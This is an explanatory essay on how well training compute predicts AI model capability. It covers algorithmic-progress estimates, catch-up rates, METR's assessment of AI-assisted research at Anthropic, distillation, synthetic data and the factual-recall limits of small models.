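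AlphaGo was trained with a great deal of compute by the standards of the time and played Go better than any human, but as Epoch AI remarks, it made no sense to ask it to do anything else. A developer could have trained a series of such programs with more and more compute and found a smooth scaling law for their strength at Go, yet none of them could have answered a history question. The correlations among language models' scores come from models that were all trained on very broad collections of text, and usually on much the same text. Among these models, more compute tends to raise scores on everything the benchmarks cover. Their breadth comes from the training data, which a compute count doesn't measure.

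## Why the compute needed for a given ability falls, and how long the proxy stays useful

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less training compute. They improve network design, choose better training text, tune the training settings, and divide the compute budget better between parameters and tokens, as DeepMind did with Chinchilla. Researchers call the combined effect algorithmic progress and measure it by how fast the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls. The name may be misleading, since Epoch AI suggests in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that most of the gain could come from better data.

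### Effective compute

Effective compute is the amount of compute that an older method would have needed to match a newer training run. If methods improve by a factor of g each year, then:

effective compute = C × g^t

C is the compute the run used, and t is the number of years since the reference date. If methods improve threefold a year and the reference date is 2023, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to a run of 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP with 2023 methods, or 27 times as much compute. At the same rate, an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would take 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP in 2026.

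*Algorithmic progress in language models* built this idea into the Chinchilla formula. It replaced the number of parameters N with an effective number, N × e^(at), and the number of tokens D with D × e^(bt), so each parameter or token counts for more every year. Since C = 6ND, effective compute grows by a factor of e^(a+b) a year even if actual compute doesn't change. The study fitted formulas of this kind to published results for hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023.

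Its central estimate was that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every eight months. This is a 2.8-fold improvement each year, or about 22,000-fold over roughly a decade. The estimate covers pre-training only.

### Why the estimates differ

An earlier estimate came from image recognition. Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 published models for *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark network, fell 44-fold from 2012 to 2019, halving about every 16 months.

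Epoch AI notes in *Revisiting algorithmic progress* that such a result depends heavily on the level of performance chosen. An old method can soon reach an easy target with extra compute alone, so better methods seem to matter little. With a hard target, the old method might need almost unlimited compute, and better methods seem to account for nearly all the progress. Hernandez and Brown warned that their 44-fold figure might greatly understate the progress in image recognition.

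Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoided relying on a single target by using the statistical method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimated the abilities of 179 models from 38 benchmarks, then related each model's ability A to its training compute:

A = k ln C + b

Here ability equals k ln C + b, where C is training compute, k is the gain in ability for each unit increase in ln C, and b is the quality of the model's methods. Three families of Llama models, each trained at four sizes with one recipe, gave an average k of 0.168. Subtracting k ln C from each model's ability gave b, which rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, excluding distilled ones. A rise of 0.297 in b allows ln C to fall by 0.297 / 0.168, or 1.77, without any loss of ability. Since e^1.77 is about 6, the compute needed for a given ability fell about sixfold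 a year.

The answer changes greatly with the family used to estimate k.

| Family used | k | Annual fall in compute needed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

A low k means extra compute adds little ability, so the calculation attributes more of the observed progress to better methods. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it, so their full range is 1- to 50-fold. When they tracked the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9-fold.

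The threefold and sixfold estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Benchmark scores reflect post-training as well as pre-training, and developers have become better at preparing models for benchmarks. Other estimates are closer to threefold. The 7.5-fold shared progress that Mertens and colleagues found works out to roughly 3.5-fold a year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

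### Catching up and advancing the frontier

A much higher estimate comes from measuring the compute developers need to reproduce an existing ability. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, found that this compute fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025.

The method used several score levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level, it selected every model that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model had, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. The median slope implied that the compute needed fell 16-fold a year. A weighted average of the slopes implied a 57-fold fall, which the post rounds to 60.

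The higher figure depends heavily on one level. At a score of 45, a line fitted to six models released within seven months implies that the compute needed fell about 30,000-fold a year. Without that level, the weighted average drops from 57-fold to about 25-fold. The median is hardly affected by such extremes, so it is the safer figure. The post's forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

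A critic replying to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that the result depended on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers were widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with a lot of compute. Removing both lowered the weighted average to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim. Other objections are harder to answer. Later models may have been trained more specifically for the tests, and many are reasoning models, which partly make up for lower training compute by using more compute per answer.

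Catching up should be faster than advancing the frontier even if the exact figures are wrong. A later developer can train a small model on text written by a larger one. It also knows that the goal is achievable, and often roughly how the leader reached it. The leader may have used far more compute than necessary because it wanted to get there first. Smaller runs also cost less, so more developers can attempt them, and the estimate counts only the successful run that used the least compute.

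Measuring how far better methods alone have advanced the frontier is harder because compute has kept growing. Researchers would need to know how capable the best models would be if compute growth had stopped. The table compares the four main estimates.

| Study | What it measures | Annual fall in compute needed | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | Matching AlexNet, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
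| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss after pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Ability of frontier models, up to 2025 | 6-fold (1 to 50) | 5 months |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at an existing score, 2023 to 2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 3 to 2 months |

### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the rate of improvement probably varies with the size of the training run, whereas all of these estimates give a single rate. When they tested individual innovations in small models, they could explain only a small part of the 22,000-fold gain.

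They started with the LSTM, a type of network commonly used in language models before the Transformer, which was introduced in 2017. A modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3. They also tested each improvement separately, and multiplying those gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with generous allowances for better data, tokenizers and other innovations they did not test, the total gain was less than a factor of 100.

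But the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. At a loss of 4.4, which takes more compute to reach, the Transformer needed 29 times less compute. Gundlach and colleagues extended the two curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and estimated a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with Transformers. Switching from Kaplan's division of compute to Chinchilla's contributed another factor of 3.7, and all the other innovations together a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

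A small difference in scaling exponents can make the gain from a new method grow with compute. Suppose the reducible loss falls as C^(−0.075) with an old method and as C^(−0.10) with a new one, where C is training compute. To match a new-method run that used C FLOP, the old method needs compute proportional to C^(0.10/0.075), or C^1.33. The gain, which is the ratio of the old method's compute to the new method's, therefore grows as C^0.33 and roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models, the gain rises by 60 per cent a year even without further inventions.

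The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the models used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of Transformers that use only some of their parameters on each token, trained with more and more compute. The series seems to become 63 per cent more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but it is always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so by that comparison the rate of progress is zero.

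This makes a single multiplier for effective compute unreliable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts two models of capability, in which T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. In the usual model, capability is A × T, so doubling A always helps as much as doubling T. In the other, capability is min(A, T) × T, so better algorithms help only until A reaches T. After that, a developer needs more compute to benefit from them. The paper offers the second model as an extreme case. It also suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were planning large runs.

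There is also some evidence against scale dependence. *Algorithmic progress in language models* tested formulas in which the exponents could change over time, and found that the changes were very small and barely improved predictions. But in historical data, newer models also tend to be larger, so it is hard to tell a better method from one that works better at scale. The experiments avoid that problem, but their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figures extend the curves by roughly five orders of magnitude. LSTMs might also have scaled better with more careful tuning.

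If gains depend on scale, a developer with little compute benefits less from new methods than the usual estimates suggest. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain over the decade was perhaps 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP. This is compatible with MIRI's estimate of rapid catching up, because their experiments included no methods after 2023 and left out post-training and learning from larger models.

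### How long a compute advantage lasts

Suppose a model used M times as much compute as a newer rival needs to have a chance of matching it at today's efficiency. If methods improve by a factor of g a year, they cancel that advantage after t years:

t = log M / log g

| Compute advantage | 3-fold a year | 6-fold | 16-fold | 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.0 years | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
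| 10 times | 2.1 years | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 100 times | 4.2 years | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

The first two columns apply to more typical progress, and the last two to the new model that needs the least compute. DeepSeek-V2 is an example of the faster progress in the last two. It beat a version of GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond with about a twentieth of the compute, and came out only 11 months after that version.

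Ranking models by compute is also uncertain at a single date, because models differ in efficiency. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold difference in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles of one developer's models. If the logarithm of efficiency follows a normal distribution with that spread, we can calculate how often the one of two models with more compute will be more capable.

| Compute advantage | Same date | Rival one year newer, 3-fold progress | 6-fold | 16-fold |
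|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 63% | 42% | 30% | 16% |
| 10 times | 87% | 72% | 60% | 41% |
| 100 times | 99% | 96% | 92% | 81% |

These percentages are only a rough guide. The 41-fold spread is uncertain, and it includes fine-tuned versions by other people, which vary more than developers' leading models. The 16-fold column makes a typical rival look too strong, because only the most compute-efficient new models improve that quickly. But the table shows that ranking models by compute is reasonably safe when they came out within a few months of each other, used similar methods, and differ in compute by at least a factor of ten. A twofold difference is weak evidence of which model is more able, even if both came out at the same time, and if they came out a year apart, the newer one is more likely to be ahead.

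A forecaster could correct for time by using effective compute, but the correction is only as accurate as the estimate of g. If the true rate is sixfold a year and the forecaster assumes threefold, the error doubles every year and reaches a factor of ten after 3.3 years. If the true rate is 16-fold, the error reaches a factor of ten after only 1.4 years. Compute is therefore most useful over short periods, when even a poor estimate of progress causes only a small error. Any law that sets a fixed compute threshold has the same problem.

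### Cheaper abilities and a higher frontier

Falling compute requirements need not reduce the advantage of the developers with the most compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why by distinguishing two effects of better methods and cheaper hardware combined. The access effect is that more developers can afford to train a model with a given level of performance. The performance effect is that every developer, including the largest, can get better performance from the same budget.

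Suppose one developer has 100 times as much compute as another, both increase their compute fivefold a year, and methods improve threefold a year for both. Each developer's effective compute then grows 15-fold a year. The smaller developer matches the leader's present ability after 1.7 years, but by then the leader's effective compute has also grown 100-fold, so the leader still has 100 times as much. If the smaller developer's compute did not grow, it would take 4.2 years to match the leader's present ability.

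Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the largest investors in compute will probably keep discovering new abilities first, including dangerous ones, while older abilities spread to many more developers. Compute can therefore still be a good guide to who is at the frontier when it no longer shows who has a particular ability. Gains that depend on scale would increase the leader's advantage, while other developers would reduce it by learning from the leader's models.

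In this example, compute growth accounts for about 60 per cent of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude. With sixfold progress in methods, that share falls to just under half. Training compute could therefore lose much of its value for forecasting the frontier if methods started to improve considerably faster.

### Research with the help of AI

Progress seems to have sped up before AI systems did much of the research. Ho and colleagues found that the abilities of frontier models rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards, but their test also detected acceleration in 38 per cent of simulations that had none. Epoch AI later found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), and attributed it to reasoning models.

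The best evidence that AI is now speeding up the research comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff for about 11 weeks, and METR published its assessment on 5 November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

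The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the estimate based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index as 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considered that number very uncertain. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they still used the models mainly as assistants.

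To double the pace at which ability improves, methods would have to improve much more than twice as fast. If ability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, as in the formula of Ho and colleagues, the pace depends on log h + log g, where h is the annual growth in compute and g is the annual improvement in methods. If h stays the same, g must rise to g² × h to double that sum. With g = 3 and h = 4, methods would have to improve 36-fold a year, and a tenfold compute advantage would last less than eight months. The required rate would be about 6-fold a year at the low end of METR's range and more than 400-fold at the high end.

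Those figures are extrapolated from a simple model and may well be too high. METR noted that the index covers easily checked tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement. METR also thought that progress between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. Using more compute per answer could also raise scores without reducing the training compute needed for a given ability.

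Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic removed much of what METR considered most useful, and co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what was behind the speed-up in Anthropic's research could help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up that research, but said it was hard to tell by exactly how much.

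The case for acceleration also depends partly on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace. Including the unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times and made that explanation much less plausible. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the following 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment.

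## How small models are made efficient, and what they keep and lose

Small models have improved so quickly that some now outscore models many times their size. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker uses such cases to argue that the link between compute and performance is weak and changing fast. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Cohere's Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM, although it has 4.5 per cent of BLOOM's parameters.

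She also looked at models with fewer than 13 billion parameters on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Over two years, the average of the best daily scores rose from 38.59 to 77.15 per cent, and more and more large models scored below the best small one.

Hooker accepts that scaling has brought persuasive gains, and that companies find it less risky to propose a bigger model than a new training technique. But she thinks the return on each unit of compute matters more than the amount. Better data, training techniques and network designs raise that return. She also considers today's networks inefficient. Training minimises the average error, so a pattern that rarely appears in the data has little influence on the parameters. Small models learn the common patterns early, and a much larger model mostly adds the "long tail" of rare ones.

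Her later paper, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, extends the argument. According to Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, it argues that scaling laws reliably predict only pre-training loss, and that results on actual tasks are "murky or inconsistent".

### Fewer parameters or less compute

Hooker's examples compare models by parameter count, not training compute. Comparing the same models by training compute, using the formula C = 6ND, gives a different result. The token counts come from *BLOOM* (2022), *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) and Meta's post announcing Llama 3 (2024).

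| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 366 billion | 2 | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 19 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 7.2 × 10²³ |

Llama 3 8B beat Falcon with about a fifth of the compute, which counts against using compute as a proxy for ability. But it used nearly twice as much compute as BLOOM, so a win over BLOOM is what we would expect if ability tracks compute, even though BLOOM has 22 times as many parameters.

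The comparison between Aya 23 8B and BLOOM can't be counted for or against the proxy, because it is unclear which model took more compute to train. *Multilingual Arbitrage* (2024) notes that Aya 23 8B is based on Cohere's Command model. Cohere has not published how many tokens it used. An 8-billion-parameter model overtakes BLOOM's compute after about 8 trillion tokens, a little over half of what Meta used.

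BLOOM was also trained on far too little text for its size. Its developers planned to use 341 billion tokens, then added 25 billion by repeating data after Hoffmann and colleagues published their results during the run. BLOOM still had about a tenth of the recommended number of tokens per parameter.

The leaderboard trend has the same problem, because models of a fixed small size have been trained with more and more compute. Llama 3's training set was seven times as large as Llama 2's, so training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 took about eight times as much compute as training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Some of the rise may also come from training models for the test tasks, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied.

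Falcon is the better example for Hooker's argument. Its developers divided their compute almost exactly as the Chinchilla rule recommends, and in November 2023 they ranked it among the three best language models in the world, with GPT-4 and PaLM-2-Large. Meta released Llama 3 8B only five months later. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts about 80 per cent more reducible loss for Llama 3 8B than for Falcon, so for the smaller model to do better, something the formula leaves out, such as better data or post-training, must have more than made up the difference. But Hooker gives no scores for the two models, so it is unclear how much better Llama 3 8B did, or on which tasks.

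### Training past the optimum

Meta estimated that the compute-optimal amount of training text for an 8-billion-parameter model is about 200 billion tokens. It trained its own model of that size on 75 times as many, and the model was still improving. Meta said that a larger model could have matched it with less training compute, but that developers generally prefer small models because they are much cheaper to run.

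The corrected Chinchilla formula can be used to estimate how much extra training compute a smaller model needs to match a larger one. A model with 34 billion parameters, trained on about 640 billion tokens, should reach the same loss as Llama 3 8B using 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a fifth of the compute Meta used. These figures are rough because the formula's constants come from a different training recipe.

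Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. Over its whole life, a model with N parameters, trained on D tokens and used on U tokens, needs:

total compute = 6ND + 2NU

Meta's smaller model takes 5.9 × 10²³ more FLOP to train than the 34-billion-parameter one, but uses about 5.2 × 10¹⁰ fewer FLOP for each token it processes in use. After about 11 trillion tokens, it has used less compute in total. A service would reach that point in three years at 10 billion tokens a day, or in 11 days at a trillion a day.

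Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, argues that developers turned to smaller models to reduce inference costs. Until early 2023, they tried to reach a given ability with the least training compute. Then ChatGPT and GPT-4 brought far more users than they had expected, and inference became a large part of the cost. Reasoning models write many tokens that the user never sees, which strengthened the incentive to make models smaller.

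Erdil estimated the sizes of closed models from their speed and price. In late 2024 OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for the original GPT-4. Erdil used a model of how fast chips can serve networks of different sizes to estimate that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters, against 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. He thought the GPT-4o estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. He didn't expect models to keep shrinking, and gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4, partly because very small models are limited no matter how good their data is.

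Overtraining makes compute a worse guide to ability. An overtrained model has used more compute than a compute-optimal model would need to reach the same loss, so anyone who infers ability from compute will tend to overrate it. With a distilled model, they will tend to underrate it.

### Learning from a larger model

In ordinary pre-training, the only information a model gets at each position is which token came next. In distillation, a larger "teacher" model gives a probability to every possible next token in the same text, and the training program adjusts the smaller "student" to match those probabilities. After "The capital of Australia is", for example, the teacher might give 90 per cent to "Canberra", 8 per cent to "Sydney" and almost nothing to "banana". The student learns the right answer and also that "Sydney" is a much more plausible mistake than "banana".

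The student's loss at each position is:

−Σ p ln q

Here p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Ordinary training is the special case in which p is 1 for the actual next token and 0 for all others. Researchers don't agree on why distillation works. The teacher's probabilities for wrong tokens may carry information, or its predictions may be less noisy than real text.

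Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured the effect with students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. They found that the student's loss L_S follows this law:

L_S = L_T + g × (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

L_T is the teacher's loss, N is the number of parameters in the student, and D is the number of tokens used for distillation. The constants differ from those in the Chinchilla formula. The factor g depends on the teacher's loss and on the loss the student would have reached through ordinary training. The law matched the results to within about 1 per cent, including for models stronger than those used to fit it.

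The teacher's size and training text affect the student only through the teacher's loss, L_T, so a large teacher trained briefly and a small one trained for a long time are equally useful if their losses are the same. As L_T falls, g rises, because a much stronger teacher is harder for the student to imitate. Beyond some point, g rises by more than L_T falls and the student gets worse, which researchers call the capacity gap. Some students ended up with a lower loss than their teachers.

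Given enough tokens or compute, ordinary training always caught up with distillation, even when the teacher's compute was not counted. The compute needed to catch up increased with the size of the student.

### Counting the teacher's compute

A distilled model's compute count normally covers only its own training. The full cost is roughly:

C = 6 N_S D_S + 2 N_T D_S + 6 N_T D_T

The subscripts S and T stand for student and teacher. The first term covers the student's training, the second the teacher's predictions on the student's text, and the third the teacher's training. Busbridge and colleagues use a more exact version of the same sum because the rough formula is inaccurate for very small models.

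For example, a student with 8 billion parameters might learn from 2 trillion tokens, using a teacher with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens.

| What the count includes | Compute (FLOP) | Relative to the usual count |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 9.6 × 10²² | 1 |
| Plus the teacher's predictions | 3.8 × 10²³ | 4 |
| Plus a tenth of the teacher's training | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 10 |
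| Plus all of the teacher's training | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 70 |

If a developer distils ten students from one teacher, a tenth of the teacher's training compute is a fair share to count toward each. Developers can also store the teacher's predictions and reuse them, which would spread the compute used to generate them across students too.

Busbridge and colleagues found that training a teacher for a single student always produces a worse student than using the same total compute to train the student directly. Distillation is worthwhile when the teacher already exists, or when the developer will also use it for other students or offer it to customers. A distilled student's training compute is therefore low largely because someone already used compute to train the teacher.

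Adding the teacher's compute doesn't produce a good proxy either. If the teacher was overtrained, its training adds a lot to the total but does little to improve the student. The law suggests that the best predictors of a student's loss are its size, its training tokens and the teacher's loss, not any single total of FLOP. The experiments also trained teachers and students on the same kind of text. A commercial teacher may have learned from private data or extensive post-training, and could pass on advantages that the student's developer couldn't get otherwise.

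Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with 40 per cent fewer parameters and only 3 per cent of the training compute. Meta later distilled the small and medium versions of Llama 4 from a larger model called Behemoth. Google's Gemma 2 9B learned from a teacher over 8 trillion tokens, according to *Multilingual Arbitrage*. Gemma's own training took 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, about as much as BLOOM's.

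### Synthetic and filtered text

A developer who can't see a teacher model's probabilities can still train another model on text the teacher has written. This is a looser form of distillation, since the text contains only the tokens the teacher chose. But the developer can ask the teacher for text that is rare on the web, such as a simple mathematics problem with every step of the reasoning written out.

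Microsoft's phi-4, released in December 2024, relied on this method more than most. It has 14 billion parameters, and much of its training text came from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that generating the text took about a quarter as much compute as phi-4's pre-training, and calls this a relatively extreme case. Training on roughly 10 trillion tokens took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual formula, so counting the synthetic text would add about 2 × 10²³, a modest correction. Counting GPT-4o's own training would add much more, but OpenAI had already trained that model, and millions of people were using it for other things.

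Changes to the method are also making its compute harder to count. The developers of Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, used models to create practice environments for post-training, including tools, tasks and rules for marking the results.

Filtering text uses less compute than generating synthetic text. For Llama 3, Meta removed near-duplicates and trained classifiers to recognise high-quality pages, using Llama 2 to produce the classifiers' training examples. Hooker cites many studies showing that removing duplicates and poor text can make up for a smaller network. Filtering hardly changes a model's FLOP count, so any gain in ability comes at about the same compute. Erdil points out that synthetic text lets a developer put more compute into each token, so total compute can grow without a larger model.

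### Ability per parameter

In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the combined result of these methods. They define a model's capability density as its effective number of parameters divided by its actual number. The effective number is how many parameters a model from a fixed reference family would need to reach the same benchmark scores. A 4-billion-parameter model that performs like an 8-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. They found that the highest density among open models doubled about every 3.3 months, which is roughly a 12-fold increase per year.

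This isn't directly comparable to the 16-fold yearly fall in compute that MIRI's researchers estimated for catching up, though the two look close, because density measures efficiency in parameters rather than training compute. Overtraining raises density without any improvement in methods. If the reference models were trained on 1 trillion tokens, the corrected Chinchilla formula would give an 8-billion-parameter model a density of 1.4 after 2 trillion tokens and 2.9 after 15 trillion. The second model would have twice the density but use 7.5 times the compute, so it would be less efficient in training compute.

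The other main objection is that Xiao and colleagues used popular tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, for which developers prepare their models more thoroughly every year. Density is still useful for predicting what will soon run on a phone, where memory use and speed depend on the number of parameters, but it is a poor guide to how fast the training compute needed for a given ability is falling.

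### How far open models lag

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are another test of how quickly models trained with less compute catch up. Not all of them are small, but the leading ones seem to have used much less training compute than the leading closed models. Epoch AI lists training compute estimates alongside scores on its Capabilities Index, and considers the estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative.

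| Model | Release | Open weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | no | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | no | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | yes | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 141 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | no | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | yes | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | yes | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

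Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it, using about an eleventh of the compute. If methods improved sixfold a year, they would take about 16 months to make up an elevenfold difference in compute. The estimate of GPT-5's compute may be too high, or Kimi's developers may have gained a lot from other companies' models. Epoch's figures leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data.

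Since January 2026, the best open models have been, on average, four months or 8 points on the index behind the best closed ones. This is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated three months and 7 points.

Open models lag further behind closed ones on tests that developers can't see. *How far behind are open models* uses 17 benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight with wholly or partly private ones. For each score level, usually in steps of five percentage points, the study measures the time between the first closed model to reach it and the first open one. The lag is 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the others. It was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 appeared, and has grown since.

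Practice on public questions, or leaked questions in the training text, would explain the difference, but there are other possible reasons. Testers often run open models through outside providers to keep private questions secret, and some providers run the models with subtle faults. OpenAI has also had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and this could inflate closed models' scores. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about 7 months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture being assembled.

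If practice is the main cause, part of the efficiency of recent low-compute models applies only to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models* suggests that the gap is probably even larger in real work, because the big closed developers have more varied data and more feedback from business customers. This is a guess, because none of the 17 benchmarks measures the gap in real work.

### Facts and reasoning

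If extra size mostly helps a model learn rare patterns, as Hooker argues, a small model should do well on common kinds of problem and badly on obscure facts.

In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many facts a network can store. They trained models on biographies of invented people, so they knew exactly how much information the text contained. A birthday, for instance, is one of 365 days, which takes about 8.5 bits to specify. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, so a birthday took up roughly four parameters. Storage fell to about 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared only 100 times.

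At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the contents of English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. So even small models have room for most common knowledge. They have more difficulty with facts that appear only a few times in the training text, and much of what the text repeats is useless but still takes up space. In their experiments, adding a large amount of junk text greatly reduced how many useful facts the models retained.

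These results imply that factual recall depends on model size, so total training compute alone can't predict it. Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B used similar amounts of training compute, but the larger model can store almost nine times as many facts. Methods that improve reasoning don't increase the number of facts a model can store.

The phi-4 technical report, by Abdin and colleagues (2024), clearly shows what small models keep and lose. GPT-4o generated much of phi-4's training text, and Erdil estimates that it has about 14 times as many parameters as phi-4. SimpleQA is a set of short questions about obscure facts.

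| Test | phi-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 56% | 51% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 80% | 75% |
| Obscure facts (SimpleQA) | 3% | 39% |

Phi-4 beat its teacher model at science and mathematics, but answered very few of SimpleQA's factual questions correctly. Part of the low score comes from post-training that taught phi-4 to decline questions it would probably get wrong, which is better than guessing, but adjusting for this could not close the 36-point gap. Zhang and colleagues found a similar split between mathematics and knowledge in the best small models.

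Small models from 2026 do even better on general tests. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them on each token. Its index value is 145, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4, a gap almost as large as that between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Qwen is clearly better at solving benchmark problems, but its higher index value isn't evidence that it knows more, because the index gives most weight to the tasks that benchmarks cover, and few of those require obscure facts. If GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, it could store about 50 times as many facts as Qwen 3.5 Flash at the same number of bits per parameter.

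A search engine can supply many of the missing facts, but it helps less when a model doesn't know enough to realise what to look for. Erdil also suspects that small models lose coherence over long passages and lack the pattern recognition that harder problems need. If so, search would not make up the whole difference.

### Beyond the tasks in the training data

Distilled models can be weak at skills that their training text didn't cover. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the fine-tuned models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, code and other abilities, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training examples covered well. They had copied ChatGPT's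 confident, well-organised style, which made their wrong answers more persuasive.

Gudibande and colleagues got larger gains from starting with a better base model than from adding more of ChatGPT's answers. Their experiment shows the limits of light fine-tuning, not of distillation in general. Their largest set of imitation data had about 150 million tokens, whereas Google used 8 trillion to train Gemma 2 9B. A student model that learns from its teacher throughout pre-training sees a far wider range of text and can learn much more than style.

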